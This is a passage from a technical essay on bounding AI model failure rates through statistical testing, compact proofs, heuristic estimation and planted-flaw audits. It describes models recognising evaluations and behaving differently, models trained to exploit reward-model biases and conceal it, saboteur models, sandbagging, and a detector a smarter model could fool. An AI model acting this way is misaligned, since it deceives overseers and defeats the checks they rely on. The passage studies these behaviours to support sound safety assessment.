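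The assessor doesn't specify how often the system fails if it has the fault, so the method uses the worst case. This puts all the remaining belief, 1 − P, on a single failure rate, q, because spreading it over several rates would only average the results that each rate would give alone.

The assessor then updates on n tests without a failure. A fault-free system is certain to pass them all, and a faulty one passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the expected failure rate after the tests is

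(1 − P) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

It remains to find the q that makes this as large as possible. If q is near 1, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if q is near 0, the fault hardly matters, so the worst value lies in between. Write q as x/n, and replace (1 − q)ⁿ by e⁻ˣ, which is very close to it when n is large. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 1 + e⁻ˣ × (1 − P)/P

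and substituting this back gives a worst-case expected failure rate of (x − 1)/n. For P = 0.5 the solution is x ≈ 1.28, so after 1,000 tests the expected failure rate is at most about 2.8 in 10,000. For P = 0.9, x ≈ 1.04 and the result is about 3.9 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the fault is absent | Worst-case expected failure rate after 1,000 passed tests | Passed tests needed to reach 1 in a million |
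|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 in 10,000 | 280,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 | 39,000 |
| 99% | 3.7 in a million | 3,700 |

Prior confidence can therefore replace tests. If an explanation of the mechanism justified raising P from 50% to 90%, it would help as much as running seven times as many tests. For the medicine model, which passed 10,000 tests, it would cut the worst-case expected number of failures in 100 million uses from about 2,800 to about 390. The difference between those two numbers is the opacity penalty under this method.

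The method gives no useful bound without some prior confidence in the model, because an assessor could otherwise be certain that the model fails in 99% of its uses and treat any number of passed tests as luck.

Other ways of being cautious can make the risk estimate far too low. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who gives a faulty system an equal chance of having any failure rate from 0 to 100%, a pessimistic assumption under which a faulty system fails half the time on average. A system like that would soon fail a test, so a clean record quickly convinces this assessor that the fault is absent. With P = 0.5 and 1,000 passed tests, the expected failure rate is about one in a million, some 280 times lower than the true worst case. The worst starting belief also depends on the claim, so the one that is worst for the expected failure rate may be too optimistic for a 95% upper bound.

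A single failure reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, since engineers withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails. But language models make ordinary mistakes all the time, so the method suits only a narrowly defined fault in them. Self-driving cars also crash, so Zhao and colleagues replace the belief that the system never fails with a belief that its failure rate is below some target. They also assume a minimum failure rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

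The assessor still has to justify P, and one source of evidence is the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones really were successes. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models, because each generation differs from the last and nobody can be sure that earlier models lacked the fault. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to validate the whole approach, from assessing confidence that software is fault-free to predicting how it will perform. Confidence based on an explanation of a model needs the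 same kind of check, against a record of how often such explanations have turned out to be right.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

All these calculations depend on representative testing, which is hard to achieve for AI models. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another environment. Suppose 1% of the medicine model's uses are of a kind that no test covered, such as questions about a drug approved after the tests. Further tests on the other 99% do not limit the failure rate on these questions, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate cannot fall below 1% without some other argument, such as evidence that the model's mechanism treats new drugs like familiar ones.

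Tests can also be too similar. If a developer produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, the results are not independent, and the model has passed far fewer than 10,000 separate tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites work showing that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

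People who want the model to fail create a different problem, because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safety training, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others. The model's failure rate in use then depends on how hard people look for such prompts, and the tests did not measure that.

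### Models that recognise tests

Even with perfectly chosen inputs, testing is not representative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or real use. The standard score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

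In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of deployment, and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so models released since then are probably at least as good. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models and found that, in every one, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

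These scores measure what models can recognise when someone asks them. It is less clear whether models notice a test unprompted and act on it. Li and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the rate at which its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

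The evaluator's caution makes statistical sense. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves safely in those. Only the other n × (1 − d) tests could have revealed a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate when it believes the situation is real rises to

3 / [n × (1 − d)]

If the model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, only the other 1,000 count, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, however many it passes. AUROC does not give d, because it measures how well a model ranks transcripts, not how often it would act on a suspicion that it is being tested. Models also mistake real use for tests. When Li and colleagues showed six models transcripts of real coding sessions, the models labelled them as tests about half the time. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might therefore behave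 well in much of real use too. Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress the recognition, but a tester who sees only the outputs cannot.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

The rule of three counts every passed test equally, although a model may have come close to failing some of them. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer today might produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the probability that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

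Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then have nearly a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, even though the model probably gave no harmful answers in the tests. Jones and colleagues estimate the trend by taking logarithms twice and fitting a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set.

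They tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their misuse experiments, the method underestimated that probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

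The method can require a very large number of attempts at each prompt to estimate a tiny probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number by steering the model towards harmful outputs, so that they appear more often, and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

The forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the rare prompts with the highest probabilities of harm. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, the tail approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it approaches one of these, the Gumbel, and that their test set is large enough to show it. They checked this only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, and they did not study deployments where the prompts differ in kind from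 those in the tests.

The assumption is reasonable if the worst failures are more extreme versions of the near misses, but not if they have a separate cause. A model trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase might show no near misses on any other prompt, so the trend would not predict the misbehavior. An assessor needs evidence about the model's mechanism or training to rule out such a cause.

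### Whether a passed test shows anything beyond itself

Some critics think that testing an opaque system gives no evidence about how it will handle untested cases. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a neural network that passes a test "has only passed that test case, and nothing more". He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but any entry they didn't check might be wrong. He thinks we trust a pocket calculator only because we have a theory of how it multiplies, and tests help to confirm that theory.

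Worden is right about any particular untested entry, but testers can estimate what share of the entries are wrong. If they pick 3,000 entries at random and all are correct, then either fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries are wrong or something with less than a 5% chance has happened. This requires no theory of the table, because the random choice of entries justifies the extrapolation.

He anticipates a Bayesian reply and answers that the prior probability that the table is entirely correct might be so small that no finite number of tests would bring it close to certainty. That objection is fair against a claim of perfection but much weaker against a claim about the failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, if the assessor gives even a one in a million chance that the fault is absent, 10,000 passed tests limit the worst-case expected failure rate to about 1 in 1,000. There is no such bound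 only if the prior is exactly zero.

Statistical testing also has a record of success with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial projects in which later use confirmed predictions based on tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical category of software, though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Worden himself accepts that a neural network could safely drive a taxi if its expected safety were better than a human driver's and nobody could sabotage it. Statistics from the road can help establish the first of these conditions.

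His second condition shows where his argument is strongest. An attacker searches the table for a wrong entry rather than picking entries at random, and needs only one, so a low share of wrong entries gives little protection.

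## Proofs and estimates that become tighter with understanding

Unlike random tests, a mathematical proof about a model's weights can cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for very small models and measures how much an explanation of the mechanism helps. This is the clearest case so far in which understanding a model tightens a bound on its failures.

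### A model small enough to prove things about

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They call this task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the model reads. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and each started training from a different random point. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

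A computer can run a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This brute-force check proves the model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes and judged each one by its length in operations and its tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

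Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running that calculation on a particular model. If the result is 95%, the model's failure rate on the task is at most 5%, and this bound needs no confidence level.

To shorten the proofs, the team used an explanation of how the models work. A model gives each of the four numbers a score, which determines how much attention that number gets. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The model then copies whatever it attends to into its output, so its output is usually the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

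### One proof, step by step

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof uses part of this explanation. The input might be, for example, 12, 30, 50, 20. The model's output depends on a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of different numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst single number in the mixture could. The proof therefore covers simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 or 30, 50, 50, 20. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original input.

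Since order hardly matters, the proof assumes the worst effect any order could have instead of checking every order. That leaves fewer than 200,000 cases, and the calculation multiplies the model's matrices once and reuses the results for all of them.

The whole proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force. On average, it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, or a failure rate of at most 4.7%. The true failure rate is 0.08%. Most of the 4.7% comes from assuming the worst about details that the explanation leaves open.

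The cubic proof saves more computation on larger tasks. For models that take 20 numbers as input, brute force would need about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

Random tests could produce a similar figure with less computation. By the rule of three, 64 passed tests give a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the failure rate. But the proof is certain, apart from computer rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left for later work. It also identifies inputs that the model is sure to get right, so an attacker has to search among the rest, and an assessor can recalculate the guarantee if users send a different mix of inputs.

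### Length, tightness and faithfulness

The team wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them shorter than the cubic proof. They measured the understanding in each strategy by its unexplained dimensionality, which is roughly the number of values someone would still have to look up in the model if the explanation's assumptions were correct. For brute force, that number is about a billion, because it looks up 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

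| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder addition of worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention, cheapest version | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

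The strategies that use more understanding mostly give weaker guarantees, because the team used the extra understanding to shorten the proofs, and a shorter proof leaves out more detail. But understanding does tighten the bound when the length stays the same. For example, the third and fourth strategies in the table are equally long. The cruder one adds up the worst cases of two parts of the model, even when those can't occur on the same input. The better one doubles the guaranteed accuracy by using the fact that one of the parts hardly varies with one of the numbers.

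Gross and colleagues found the same effect when they compared models. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. This pattern was on average 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the attention scores, but the ratio varied between models. In models with a higher ratio, the explanation was more faithful and the same strategy gave a tighter guarantee. But even for the kind of strategy that showed this relationship most clearly, the ratio accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness.

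### Errors that compound

The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. A model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The team removed the main patterns from each matrix, and the remainder looked like noise. They call the effects of such remainders structureless errors.

They calculated that, in one model, this noise could shift the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Each step up in the number raises the score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise alone is too small to put a smaller number ahead of a larger one.

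Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. Without that multiplication, the prover has to allow for the worst way the four remainders might combine. The team's best method gave a bound of 5.67, still less than one step. A method that needed less computation gave 97, enough to hide a difference of about 14 steps. The crudest gave 2,732, far more than the whole range from 0 to 63. Using the bound of 97 instead of the tighter one lowered the accuracy the team could guarantee for this model from 64% to 29%.

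This drop in the guarantee is an exact measure of an opacity penalty. The model was the same in both proofs, and the guarantee fell only because the proof that took less computation contained less information about how the matrices combine. Such a penalty can be far too large as an estimate of the risk. The 29% is a valid lower bound on accuracy but a poor estimate of it, since this kind of model is almost always right.

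In a large model, the problem would probably be much worse. If the bound for each layer were three times too loose and the looseness multiplied from layer to layer, the overall bound would be about 59,000 times too loose after ten layers. Large language models have many more than ten. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research would not remove this looseness as long as the proof had to cover the worst case.

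In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross gives the example of a set of directions chosen at random. Proving how close they are to being at right angles requires comparing every pair, unless someone solves open problems in theoretical computer science. If the directions followed a system, a proof could take less computation. Gross therefore wonders whether researchers could rearrange a network so that the parts that happen to work on average would do so systematically. He says he has not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling the proofs up.

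### Proofs for other small networks

The Max-of-K models contained only attention, without the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the layers of neurons that make up much of an ordinary transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what the neurons produced together, but could confirm it only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. There are known ways to bound the error of such an approximation, so they could bound the error in the neurons' output without running all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

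Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test rival explanations of how networks with one hidden layer work out the result of rearranging five objects twice. Two earlier teams had published different explanations, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, with a proof that ran three times as fast as brute force. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, so the explanation may be incomplete for those networks.

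Their checking program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the explanation is false, the two networks differ a lot and the guarantee is weak but still correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. A regulator who used such a checker would not have to trust the developer's explanation, because a convincing but false one would not reduce the penalty.

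All these networks have a single layer. The one Yip and colleagues studied is probably among the largest with a bound of this kind, and the bound covers only part of its computation. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models. They say much depends on whether researchers can find detailed and faithful explanations of large models.

### Estimates without proof

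Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the compounding errors by replacing worst cases with typical ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing this idea. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, in which they treat the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless they know of a reason to think otherwise.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much sampling we could avoid by understanding a model. Suppose a program labels an answer catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one answer in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophic answer is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ answers, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million.

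Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate rare events in actual language models, specifically how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction on inputs from a specified distribution. Plain sampling with n samples almost always gives an estimate of zero when the probability is well below 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

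They tested two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs were. The other kind extrapolates from the model's activations. One version splits each activation into a part that pushes towards the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 real activations into a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the token. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, so the experiment gave only limited support to the idea that knowledge of a model's internals is the best basis for these estimates.

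*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no suitable input and returned zero. The recombination method treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an assessor of a deployed model would not have.

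Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one in ten of the activations that reach each of six stages passes it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million, and each stage is common enough to measure. They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it erred upwards, which a safety assessor might reasonably prefer.

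### Matching and beating sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure for it to use.

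ARC has reached the goal for one kind of untrained network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on an input. The algorithm can also track relationships among three or more neurons, which improves accuracy but takes more computation.

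The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in a layer. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

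The algorithm's advantage over plain sampling was largest for rare events. With about 5,700 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,700. With similar computing effort, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

Trained networks are much harder to handle than random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm tracks only the simplest relationships between neurons, while training can make particular complicated ones important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which complicated relationships to track, and to update that advice as the network trains.

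ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, shows that this research is still far from its goal. One of its larger models has 432 parameters, and ARC says that matching sampling on most models of this kind would be "a major research breakthrough". In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes its research agenda as "an ambitious bet".

### What an estimate gives up

A heuristic estimate can be far too low. If the three conditions in ARC's example share a cause and always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. A prover would have to prove that the conditions are independent before multiplying their probabilities.

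*Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example. A rough argument suggests that a function's average output is 0, but the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. ARC thinks the algorithm should then estimate the average as 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is almost 0, because it has found nothing in the function's structure that connects those inputs to the others. In ARC's intended use, an output of 1 means a catastrophe, so an assessor with an incomplete explanation could see 100 catastrophes in 100 tests and still get an estimate near zero. ARC believes that if the function always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, which would correct the estimate. Until someone finds it, the assessor should trust the tests over the estimate.

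A compact proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation of the model leaves out, while a heuristic estimate assumes nothing unusual happens there. The estimate avoids the very loose bounds that result when worst-case errors compound, but gaps in the explanation can lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it.

An estimate may also depend on an explanation that nobody can check. ARC expects the explanation to be as large as the network in some cases, and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would produce it by tracking the network's training, and its accuracy guarantee would hold on average over random training runs. ARC does not require the explanation to be verifiable, because verifiability could multiply the computing time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. A regulator would then have to trust the process that produced the explanation,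 and a developer who wanted a low risk estimate could tamper with that process. With a compact proof, tampering with the explanation could only weaken the guarantee.

### Whether AI provers change what is feasible

AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems. This method suits compact proofs well, because the checker would reject any mistake and nobody would need to trust the AI. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies by hand for one simple task. An AI system could try many more strategies, look for tighter bounds on structureless errors, and search for explanations of models that no person has time to study.

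Even a very capable prover can find a short proof only if one exists. If a network's errors stay small because thousands of weights happen to cancel out, the shortest proof may be hardly shorter than running the network on every input. Running a language model on every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Developers might have to train models differently so that short proofs exist, which may make the models less capable.

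The statement to be proved also has to be true. If some prompt makes a language model give a harmful answer, nobody can prove that the model never does so. The theorem would have to limit how often the model gives harmful answers, which requires a mathematical description of the prompts people will send. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could use random numbers as inputs, and they list handling inputs known only from examples as a challenge for future work.

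Harm needs a formal definition too. For Max-of-K, a wrong answer is any number other than the largest. For the medicine model, whether an answer leads to a fatal dose depends on the person's health, their other medicines and how they read the answer. The developer might be able to prove that the model never recommends more than the maximum dose in a fixed table, but a patient could still die after taking a smaller dose that was dangerous with another drug.

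ARC proposes a "catastrophe detector", a second AI system that labels the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. This gives harm a mathematical definition, but ARC accepts that the detector would be imperfect and that a smarter model could fool it. A proof would therefore bound only how often the detector raises an alarm, and the assessor would still have to estimate how often it misses a catastrophe.

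## Experiments that measure what looking inside a model is worth

No one has a proof of this kind for a deployed language model, so an assessor who wants to give credit for knowledge of its internals needs other evidence. Planted-flaw audits provide some. In these, one group of researchers trains a hidden flaw into a model, and another group, or an AI agent, looks for it. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, the experiment can measure how often a method finds a flaw that exists. That rate determines how much an audit that finds nothing should lower a risk estimate.

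### The odds rule for a clean audit

Let D be the detection rate, the probability that an audit raises an alarm when the model has the flaw. Let F be the false alarm rate, the probability that it raises an alarm when the model doesn't. A flawed model then gets a clean result with probability 1 − D, and a sound one with probability 1 − F. By Bayes' theorem, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a flaw by

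(1 − D) / (1 − F)

Suppose a reviewer gives a 5% probability (odds of about 0.053) that a model has a certain hidden flaw. An audit with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate finds nothing. The odds fall to a third of what they were, and the probability falls to about 1.7%. If the audit had a 20% detection rate and the same false alarm rate, the probability would fall only to about 4.5%.

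Even with no false alarms, the multiplier cannot be lower than 1 − D, so an audit needs a detection rate of at least 99% to cut the odds a hundredfold. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would require testing the audit on about 300 planted flaws without a miss.

Published detection rates usually come from far fewer trials. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, with a human reviewing the transcripts. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true detection rate from 35% to 93%. In the example above, the probability of a flaw after a clean audit would then range from 3.7% down to 0.4%.

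Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. With so few models, these results are consistent with a detection rate as low as 29% and a false alarm rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result applies only to models that don't hide what they are doing.

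Having only a few trials affects the upper bound more than the central estimate. Someone who had no opinion about the detection rate before seeing the audit find 7 of 10 planted flaws should expect it to find the next one with a probability of 67%, which leaves a 1.9% chance of a flaw after a clean audit. Whether real flaws are like the planted ones matters more than the number of trials. If the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the audit finds 70% of real flaws or only 20%, the average is 45%, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw only to 3.1%.

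### One hidden objective, several audits

The planted flaw that researchers have studied most is in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. During training, a second system, called a reward model, usually scores a language model's answers, and these scores can be biased. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the flaw was planted. The model first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model is exploiting what it has learned about reward models, not just that it writes odd recipes.

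In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in the earlier audits depended crucially on access to the training data, which an outside assessor of a commercial model would rarely have.

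Anthropic then gave the same task to an AI agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had used this task while developing the agent, so the success rate on an unfamiliar flaw could be lower.

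Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to those successes, but their contributions were hard to separate. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second model that separates a network's activations into features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded when the autoencoder had trained on the same invented documents as the flawed model, and failed when it had not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way of searching the training data for documents that revealed the flaw.

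A replication on an openly available model gives more reason to think that a model's internals hold information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and then trained the model not to reveal it. An automated interrogator could get the model to confess before this last step, but afterwards confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator knew the objective. Having the model write the user's next message, or continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, had sometimes worked on the original model but also failed here.

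The team then looked at the 20 features that were most active when the model was about to answer. One was active both where the model exploited a bias, for instance by giving needless decimal places or recommending a film, and where the training documents described the Oxford study. The autoencoder had never trained on those documents. But the same feature responds to chemistry, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an uninformed auditor to the objective.

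### AuditBench

Testing a method on one model with one flaw cannot show how well it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. The flaws were 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. For each combination, they used a weaker method to train one version not to confess and a stronger method to train another.

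The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Behavioural tools change how the agent prompts the model, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer. Internal tools read or change the model's activations. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

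The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a behavioural one in which a second AI system wrote many varied openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text. Two other behavioural tools that used a second AI system in this way reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

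The table applies the odds rule to these rates, starting from a 5% probability of a flaw. The false alarm rate of 10% is an assumption, because AuditBench didn't measure one. Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, and an agent that must name ten suspected flaws would also name ten for a sound model.

| Audit | Flaws found | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 3.6% |
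| Best behavioural tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| Chat only, easiest models | 40.2% | 3.4% |
| Internal tools, easiest models | 46.9% | 3.0% |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 4.4% |

Even where the internal tools worked best, they would have justified a reduction only about 0.4 percentage points larger than the one chat alone justified.

On some models, internal tools helped much more than they did on average. On one easy model with the bias against AI regulation, chat alone found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But two behavioural tools each reached 15. For another flaw, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, while a behavioural tool found it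 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

An assessor who has already run good behavioural tests needs to know how many of the remaining flaws an internal tool would find. AuditBench doesn't measure this, because its agent had only one extra tool at a time. An internal tool with a low overall detection rate could still be very useful if it caught flaws that other methods missed. Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, is a plausible example. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors who could see only the models' behaviour failed to identify the sandbagging models.

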